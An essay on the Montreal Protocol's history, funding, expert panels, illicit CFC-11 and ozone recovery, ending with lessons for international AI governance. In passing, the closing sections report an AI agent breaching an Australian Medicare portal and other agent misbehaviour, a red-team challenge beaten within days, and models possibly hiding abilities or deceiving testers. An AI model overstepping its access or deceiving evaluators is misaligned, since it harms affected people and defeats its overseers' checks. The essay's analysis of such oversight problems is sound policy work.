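The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the most important countries, above all the United States, stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if they acted alone. American officials had estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country acted, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths over more than a century. If every country took part, the estimated benefits rose to about $3.6 trillion. How the officials valued lives so far in the future is debatable, but the estimated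 benefits of acting alone were more than sixty times the costs, so acting alone would have been worthwhile even if the officials had greatly overestimated them.

In the terms of the example, the United States would have gained far more than 5 from its own cut and faced no dilemma. That explains why it pushed for a treaty, but not why a small, poor country with little skin cancer and a growing need for refrigerators would sign, which Barrett's account explains better. The two explanations complement each other, although Sunstein's explains more of what happened in 1987, when the treaty had few members and the trade ban had not yet begun.

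### Paying for the poorer countries

Under the 1987 text, developing countries could delay each step by ten years as long as they used less than 0.3 kg of the listed gases per person. The text also included a promise to "facilitate" aid, but no amount. China and India did not sign. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. In the example above, if a fund covered 4 of a country's cost of 5, joining would be worthwhile once five others had joined, rather than seven.

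The fund still finances the later phase-outs. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that the parties approved $695 million at their meeting in Kigali in November 2026. The treaty's technical panel had estimated that 2027–2029 would need $1.28 to $1.75 billion, according to Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil's HVACR sector* (2026). The approved amount is about 40 to 54% of that estimate.

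### A committee of people who wanted substitutes

Article 6 required expert panels to review the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990. Three panels now advise the governments, which make the decisions. One assesses the atmosphere, another assesses the effects on health and the environment, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) reports on which uses can end, how soon and at what cost.

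Andersen helped to found TEAP and co-chaired it for many years. When he and Vic Buxton of Canada set up its first technical group, they recruited engineers from organisations already committed to protecting the ozone layer rather than trying to balance interests. They expected people whose employers needed an alternative to work harder to find one. They also wanted members who could act on their own findings. The chair of the halon committee headed the National Fire Protection Association, which set the standards for where halon had to be used. Whenever his committee found a replacement for one of halon's uses, he could withdraw the association's approval for that use. Members from the coast guard had the international shipping rules changed to prohibit halon on ships, where it had once been compulsory.

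Some of the solutions came from people who met on the panel. Engineers from military suppliers and communications firms developed a way of soldering that left nothing to clean off, so it didn't need a CFC solvent. It also made the electronics more reliable. The engineers patented the method and gave the patent to the public.

The work covered about 240 separate industrial sectors, by Andersen's count, and every weapons system in every armed force turned out to depend on ozone-depleting chemicals somewhere. TEAP's advice also affected the order of the cuts. Methyl chloroform, another solvent, lasts only a few years in the air, so ending its use lowered chlorine levels much faster than the same effort on CFCs would have. Andersen thinks industry stopped using most of it within about two and a half years.

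Choosing members this way creates a conflict of interest, because engineers from a company with a substitute to sell have a reason to declare the old chemical unnecessary and their own product the best replacement. Andersen says he can find almost no valid criticism of any of the panels' findings, but he is judging his own work. Better evidence for the findings is that many sectors met their deadlines early and consumers hardly noticed the change. If an expert had wrongly promised that a substitute was ready, refrigerators would have broken down and exposed the false claim.

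### Did industry already have substitutes?

Solomon calls it a myth that the chemical companies already had replacements ready and stood to profit from a ban, though people often explain the treaty this way. Whether replacements were ready depended on the use. Other propellants for spray cans had been on the American market since the 1970s, and Andersen says aerosols and convenience cosmetics still made up about 30% of CFC use in 1987. Countries could therefore make most of a 50% cut with products that were already available.

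Otherwise, the timing supports Solomon. In January 1988, four months after the signing, the telephone company AT&T announced that a solvent made from orange and lemon peel could clean half of its electronics at least as well as CFC-113. Around the same time, car makers began developing equipment to recycle the CFCs in air conditioners, and food-packaging companies pledged to stop using CFCs in foam within a year. DuPont had known for years of candidate refrigerants without chlorine, but had slowed its research on them around 1980, when regulation seemed less likely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market. Companies still had to test the new refrigerants and build factories to make them, and they had no reason to pay for this until governments made it clear that CFCs would become scarce.

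The companies had an idea of where to look for CFC substitutes and some confidence that they would find them, which was enough to soften their opposition. Most of the substitutes were developed because of the treaty.

### The world without a treaty

In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues modelled a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065 that world had lost two-thirds of its ozone, the hole over Antarctica lasted all year, and summer sun in a city such as Washington burned fair skin in about five minutes. The EPA estimated in 2020 that the Montreal Protocol will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million resulting deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

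CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, estimates that the treaty's original measures will avert up to 1 °C of warming by 2050. In a 2021 model study, Paul Young and colleagues put the figure at about 2.5 °C by 2100. A third of that warming would have occurred because plants damaged by ultraviolet light would have absorbed less carbon dioxide.

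These scenarios show what unlimited CFC production would have done. They assume that nobody would have reacted for eighty years, which is hard to believe if people were getting sunburned in five minutes. A more realistic alternative to the 1987 treaty is a later one. The delay would still have been very harmful, but the benefit of signing in 1987 is smaller than the headline numbers.

### Is the ozone layer recovering?

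Ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to their level before the hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 UN ozone assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the next assessment is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

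The size of the hole in any single year is a poor guide to this trend. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992. Its peak ozone loss was 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) reports that it averaged 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season and that ozone over the South Pole fell to 105 DU on 17 October. Weather caused the difference, since levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had barely changed. The waves of air that usually disturb the polar vortex were unusually weak in 2026, which left a larger area cold enough for the clouds to form. With the chlorine levels of 2000, the 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger.

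In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (2025), Peidong Wang, Solomon and colleagues used a method from climate research to separate recovery from weather. They ran models to find the months and heights at which ozone should increase as the chemicals decline, and how much ozone varies naturally. They then found the same pattern in satellite measurements since 2005, with 95% confidence that natural variation had not produced it. This is much stronger evidence than several years of small holes, because a few mild winters could shrink the hole but would be unlikely to restore ozone in just the months and layers that the models predicted.

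### Substitutes that warmed the climate

The first replacements for CFCs included hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which destroy far less ozone but still contain chlorine. The parties treated them as a temporary measure. Next came hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone. Andersen says HFCs replaced about 15% of the ozone-depleting chemicals. But HFCs are strong greenhouse gases. A tonne of HFC-134a, the standard refrigerant in car air conditioners, warms the climate about 1,300 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide.

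Replacing CFC-12 with HFC-134a was better for both the ozone layer and the climate, because CFC-12 warms the climate several times more than HFC-134a does. The protocol's 1987 preamble already mentions the climatic effects of the listed gases, so it would be unfair to say that the chemists who replaced CFCs repeated Midgley's mistake of checking only for the danger they already knew about. HFCs became a problem because the treaty didn't limit them while demand for cooling kept growing.

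In 2007 Andersen and four colleagues, led by the Dutch scientist Guus Velders, calculated that the Montreal Protocol had already done more for the climate than the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would have done if every country had joined and met its target. Andersen had put the team together because he thought the parties to the Montreal Protocol had grown complacent. The parties sped up the HCFC phase-out the same year. In 2009 the team published a second paper, which made the case for limiting HFCs, and in 2016 the parties agreed to cut them in the Kigali Amendment. This came nearly thirty years after the first treaty and required stretching the treaty's rules, since HFCs do not harm ozone. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

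### The CFC-11 that should not have existed

Article 7 requires each government to report its own production, imports and exports. By 2010 governments were reporting almost no CFC-11 production. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues found that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter. Leaks from old equipment were unlikely to explain the increase, so someone was probably making CFC-11 again.

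The next year another group used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. A campaign group had already found foam makers there using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. The Chinese government raided factories, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level.

The treaty's supporters can fairly count this as a success, because the violation was discovered and stopped. But the reporting system missed it for years. Scientists detected it with air-monitoring stations they had built for research, and they could locate the source only because two of the stations happened to be downwind. The origin of the rest of the increase remains unknown, and much of the world has no station close enough to trace emissions to a factory.

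Some large emissions are legal under the protocol. The parties later exempted chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, assuming that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that these exempt uses are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) estimates that these uses and space debris could together delay it by up to a decade. Governments have been slow to decide how to respond when measured emissions differ from reported ones. According to IISD, this gap was one of the more contentious items on the agenda at their 2025 meeting.

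## What the case is said to teach about AI

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, gives an annual award to people who made the present much better without getting much recognition at the time. On 16 September 2021, the anniversary of the Montreal Protocol's signing, it honoured Joseph Farman, who had died in 2013, for discovering the ozone hole; Susan Solomon for explaining it; and Stephen Andersen for helping industry replace CFCs. Each winner receives $50,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to IGSD's *Stephen O. Andersen Earns Future of Life Award*. The announcement presents the winners' work as a model for dealing with climate change and does not mention AI. Other people made the connection to AI, mostly to argue that governments could agree to limit it as they did CFCs.

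### Could ozone loss have ended agriculture?

The Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2021* (2021) credits the winners with helping to avert a catastrophe that "could have ended agriculture worldwide". If that were right, the treaty would be a precedent for preventing the worst outcomes, which is how people who fear AI would like to use it.

Gilgallon (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, gives the institute's reasoning. Without the treaty, the ozone layer would have collapsed by 2050, and the UV index would have reached 30 by 2070 (anything above 11 is extreme). The extra warming would have caused ecosystems and agriculture to collapse.

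The main support for this is a model study published a month before the award. Young, Harper and colleagues (2021) estimated in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* that without the treaty, plants and soils would hold 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century. Young told Eos that plants would then be taking up only 15% as much carbon as they would with the treaty. His co-author Anna Harper went further, speaking of "a catastrophic collapse of forests and croplands" by mid-century in the University of Exeter's *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming, research shows*.

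The treaty's own panel on environmental effects was more careful. In *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion, UV radiation, and interactions with climate*, Barnes, Robson and colleagues (2022) pointed out that the model's main assumption was that plants lose 3% of their mass for every 10% increase in UV-B, the part of ultraviolet light that ozone mostly blocks. Experiments had not shown that this holds for the model's increase of about 400%. By simple arithmetic, extending the rule in a straight line gives a loss of 120%, which is impossible. If each further 10% rise instead removes 3% of the remaining mass, the loss is about 40%. The model also left out the protective compounds that plants make under strong ultraviolet light.

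A 40% loss of plant growth would have been disastrous for farming but would not have ended it. In a later assessment, *Interactive effects of changes in UV radiation and climate on terrestrial ecosystems*, Barnes, Robson and colleagues (2023) credit the treaty with preventing large-scale harm to agricultural productivity, and the evidence does not support a stronger claim.

### Harris, Raskin and Solomon on inevitability

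In September 2025 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the effects of technology, interviewed Solomon for their podcast, Your Undivided Attention. In the episode, *The Crisis That United Humanity*, they describe AI as a trap in which every company and country expects that slowing down would let a rival win. People conclude that the race is inevitable and nobody looks for a way out, which makes the belief self-fulfilling. Harris hopes the ozone story will break this "spell". Center for Humane Technology's *From Ozone to AI* makes the same appeal.

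The success with CFCs is enough to refute the claim that countries never agree to limit a profitable technology. But one success is little evidence of whether they will agree on AI, or whether an agreement would work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, lists historical precedents for its articles but warns that a precedent shows a plan can be carried out, "not that it will be effective".

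The episode's web page also gets the precedent wrong. *The Crisis That United Humanity* (Center for Humane Technology, 2025) says that representatives of all 198 countries came to Montreal to sign in 1987, but there were about 25 signatories, as Solomon says in the interview. The mistake makes agreement look much easier than it was. It also hides what may be the most useful lesson for AI, that a small group of countries started and used trade restrictions and money to bring in the rest.

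Solomon attributes the success to what she calls the three Ps. The problem was personal, because people fear cancer. It was perceptible, because anyone could see the loss of ozone on a satellite map. And there were practical solutions, some of them surprisingly simple. The hosts suggested that AI companions could make the dangers of AI personal, since people see friends and relatives becoming attached to the companions. They compared this to the discovery of ozone loss over the Arctic, closer to where people live.

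She was less hopeful about AI than they were. She said people have to demand change, and she doubts that anything would have happened on ozone if Americans hadn't given up spray cans. Their boycott cost American companies sales while European producers gained, which put pressure on Washington to seek an agreement. CFCs were also not profitable enough for the chemical companies to fight very hard for them, whereas AI companies expect to make enormous amounts of money. When Harris argued for committing to another path, she replied that this reflected his values and that other people might welcome any new technology. She also said that people have nothing to compare AI to, while the public in the 1980s had already seen action on smog and the pesticide DDT succeed.

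Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) rejects the emphasis on consumers and credits a binding treaty backed by trade sanctions and aid for poorer countries. It is right about how CFC production ended, because the treaty covered uses that shoppers could not boycott, such as the solvent used to clean circuit boards. But it also denies that millions of people switched away from sprays. In the United States they did, and their boycott helped make the treaty possible.

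The public may be more favourable to limits on AI than Solomon suggests. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites surveys suggesting that people in the United States and Britain would support limiting AI development. However, people can tell a pollster this without changing their behaviour, and Solomon was talking about people who stopped buying something.

Near the end she proposed judging any new technology by how hard a mistake would be to undo. A mistake with CFCs is hard to undo because they stay in the air for decades. With AI, the difficulty depends on how a company releases a model. The company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall the copies once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

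### What treaty proposals take from Montreal

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie (2025) name three conditions that allowed the Protocol to succeed: clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives, and economic arrangements that dealt with who would bear the cost. They think AI will be harder because it moves faster, involves more varied actors and gives competitors more to lose.

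Grey and Segerie's three conditions for agreement fit the 1990 treaty much better than the 1987 one. In 1987, scientists still disagreed about the cause of the ozone hole, many uses of CFCs lacked a tested substitute, and the fund for poorer countries did not exist. Much of what they treat as a condition came after the first agreement and partly because of it, so governments need not wait for all three before making an agreement on AI. Solomon draws a similar lesson, though she misremembers the 1987 cut in production as only a freeze.

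Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, builds on the 1985 Vienna Convention to propose how limits on AI would end, a question most proposals leave open. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have capped the computing power anyone may use to train a model, as Scher and colleagues propose. Members would want to raise the cap once that was safe, but nobody can yet define what safety would require. The Vienna Convention's members had a similar problem and agreed to do research first and set limits later. Finke reverses the order by applying the cap from the start. Members would then have five years to set up an organisation and agree on its conditions for relaxing the cap. If they failed, they could agree to extend the cap by two years or let it end.

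Under Finke's plan, the limits would lapse after five years if members deadlocked. The Montreal Protocol avoided this weakness. Under its 1987 terms, the 50% cut would take effect unless a large majority voted against it, so a deadlock would not have stopped it. Finke warns that developers who expect a fixed term to run out would spend it preparing for a burst of development afterwards, and the plan's five-year term encourages the same behaviour. A cap that stayed in place until members agreed to relax it would be closer to the Protocol, though fewer governments would sign it.

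Finke's appendix on earlier treaties compares the exit clauses of the ozone treaties and the Paris climate agreement. The clauses are nearly identical, except that a country must wait four years before leaving the ozone treaties and three before leaving Paris. The United States has used the Paris clause twice, but no country has ever left the ozone treaties, so something other than the wording of the clause must be keeping countries in. A country that left the Protocol would face its trade restrictions and, if it were poorer, lose its funding, and would gain only the right to make chemicals that few customers still want.

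An AI agreement would need its own way to deter members from leaving. Finke's proposal would allow them to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest-built large data centre has taken to construct. Finke assumes that the main penalty for breaking the rules would be a damaged reputation, which is a much weaker deterrent than a trade ban. Finke also mentions proposals under which members would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and could shut it down by withholding them. This would work more like the Protocol's trade measures, but each government would have to give its rivals the power to disable its own computers.

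Finke suggests that governments could restrict systems with particular abilities instead of capping computing power. Examples include copying themselves without help or carrying out cyberattacks above a certain level. This is closer to how the Protocol weighted each gas by the damage it does. But unlike a gas's effect, a model's measured abilities can depend on the tester, because the model may show an ability only when prompted in the right way.

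Some proposals go well beyond anything in the ozone treaties. The Protocol's technical panel only gave advice, and private companies went on making the chemicals. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that only one international body be allowed to develop advanced AI. Finke considers a similar project and worries that it would need unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful compared with any one member.

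### Why CFCs were easier to limit

Solomon estimates that about a dozen companies made CFCs, mostly in the United States, Europe and Japan. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, also comes from a small number of companies, so the two cases differ less in this respect than they seem to. How quickly others catch up matters more. Finke puts China's best models about seven months behind the American ones, and a country that close behind has little reason to accept a limit that preserves its rival's lead.

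CFCs were also a means to an end, and refrigerator buyers did not care which gas was used. With AI, the ability that customers pay for, such as working for hours without supervision, may be the dangerous one, so a safe substitute is harder to imagine. Solomon offers a partial reply in her interview. In 1970 the US Clean Air Act ordered car makers to cut several pollutants from new cars by 90%, before anyone knew how. The industry told Washington it was impossible, but during a break in one meeting a General Motors engineer privately told a committee aide that they could build a clean car if the government required one. Car makers met the requirement slightly late, using the catalytic converter.

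The engineers could measure exhaust emissions, but it is harder to measure how well an AI system's safeguards work. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers in ten test cases, and none succeeded in all ten. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded within five days. A regulator who had relied on the first result would have approved the system too early.

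This problem of measurement seems to be the deepest difference between the two cases. Governments could count CFCs in tonnes, and scientists could check the total by sampling the air. Computing power is the closest equivalent for AI, but Finke concedes that models would keep improving under a fixed cap as developers found better data and methods. Members could lower the cap regularly, much as the parties to the Protocol tightened theirs, but they would still need to know by how much. They would also have no equivalent of air sampling to reveal secret training runs.

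Armies depended on CFCs too, but keeping them would not have helped one army defeat another, whereas governments expect advanced AI to bring a military advantage. Rivals have agreed to limit weapons before, and most of the treaties in Finke's survey are about arms. Arms treaties have a worse record than the ozone treaties, however. Japan gave notice to end the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of proposals modelled on nuclear and other institutions, adds that governments lack a shared view of AI's dangers comparable to the view of nuclear dangers that formed after Hiroshima. If military value determines whether governments will limit AI, arms control is a better precedent than the ozone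 treaties, and it gives less cause for optimism.

Finke's own main objection to copying the ozone treaties is that AI moves too fast. The paper describes ozone depletion as slow and roughly linear, which understates how fast CFC use was growing before 1974, but AI is still much faster. Thirty months passed between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, more than four times the American lead over China in AI. The best answer to the objection is to copy the Protocol's rule for tightening existing limits by vote, without waiting for every country to ratify the change.

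### The state of negotiations in late 2026

Finke wrote in July 2026 that efforts to reach an international agreement were at a very early stage. Later that month more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and opposes a general pause, proposed national legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

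These are requests and proposals, so AI has not yet reached the equivalent of the Vienna Convention. It is ahead in one respect, because the head of a leading AI company is asking for rules, whereas CFC producers spent the 1970s denying that there was a problem. His motives may be mixed. American CFC producers also had mixed motives when they wanted their European competitors bound by the same limits, but this did not make the ozone treaty less useful.

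### Would anyone notice in time?

All these proposals draw their lessons from the treaty. The discovery of the ozone hole also suggests a lesson about monitoring, which none of them develops. Scientists already had a theory of the danger, but they were slow to recognise the hole because they doubted strange readings and did not share them. AI companies could likewise be slow to recognise a danger if they dismissed strange behaviour as a bug and kept the records to themselves.

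A 2026 case allows a rough test. In June an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The agent was OpenAI's, and the government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

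Theory came before evidence here too, since researchers had warned for years that agents might act in ways nobody intended. The delay in sharing information also resembles the one in the ozone case, but it may have a different cause. NASA and the British Antarctic Survey had no reason to hide their data and failed to reach the right people, whereas a company whose product has broken into a government system has an obvious reason to keep quiet. The remedy is better monitoring if OpenAI took most of the three months to notice the breach, or a legal duty to report if it noticed early. The dates alone don't show that anyone mistook the breach for an error, so that part of the comparison remains untested.

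A more serious problem with the comparison is that the two cases involved detecting different kinds of things. The breach was a single event with an identifiable source, so people could discover and explain it without decades of measurements or an expedition. The ozone hole was a trend that showed up only when someone compared readings from different years.

AI has no equivalent of the Halley ozone record. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The agents may have behaved worse in those months, or OpenAI may have searched those months more thoroughly. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out and how the company looked for problems. Public databases don't settle the question either, because they contain only incidents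 that somebody noticed and reported. One that Finke cites counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 to malicious actors, so its total is a poor measure of how often AI systems go wrong by themselves.

To keep a steadier record, companies would need to run the same tests on each new model and report incidents as a share of all tasks. Even these results would be less reliable than ozone readings from a Dobson instrument, because ozone absorbs ultraviolet light in the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. Grey and Segerie list deception, meaning producing misleading output when this brings some advantage, among the dangerous abilities of AI. A model with this ability could produce normal results throughout testing.
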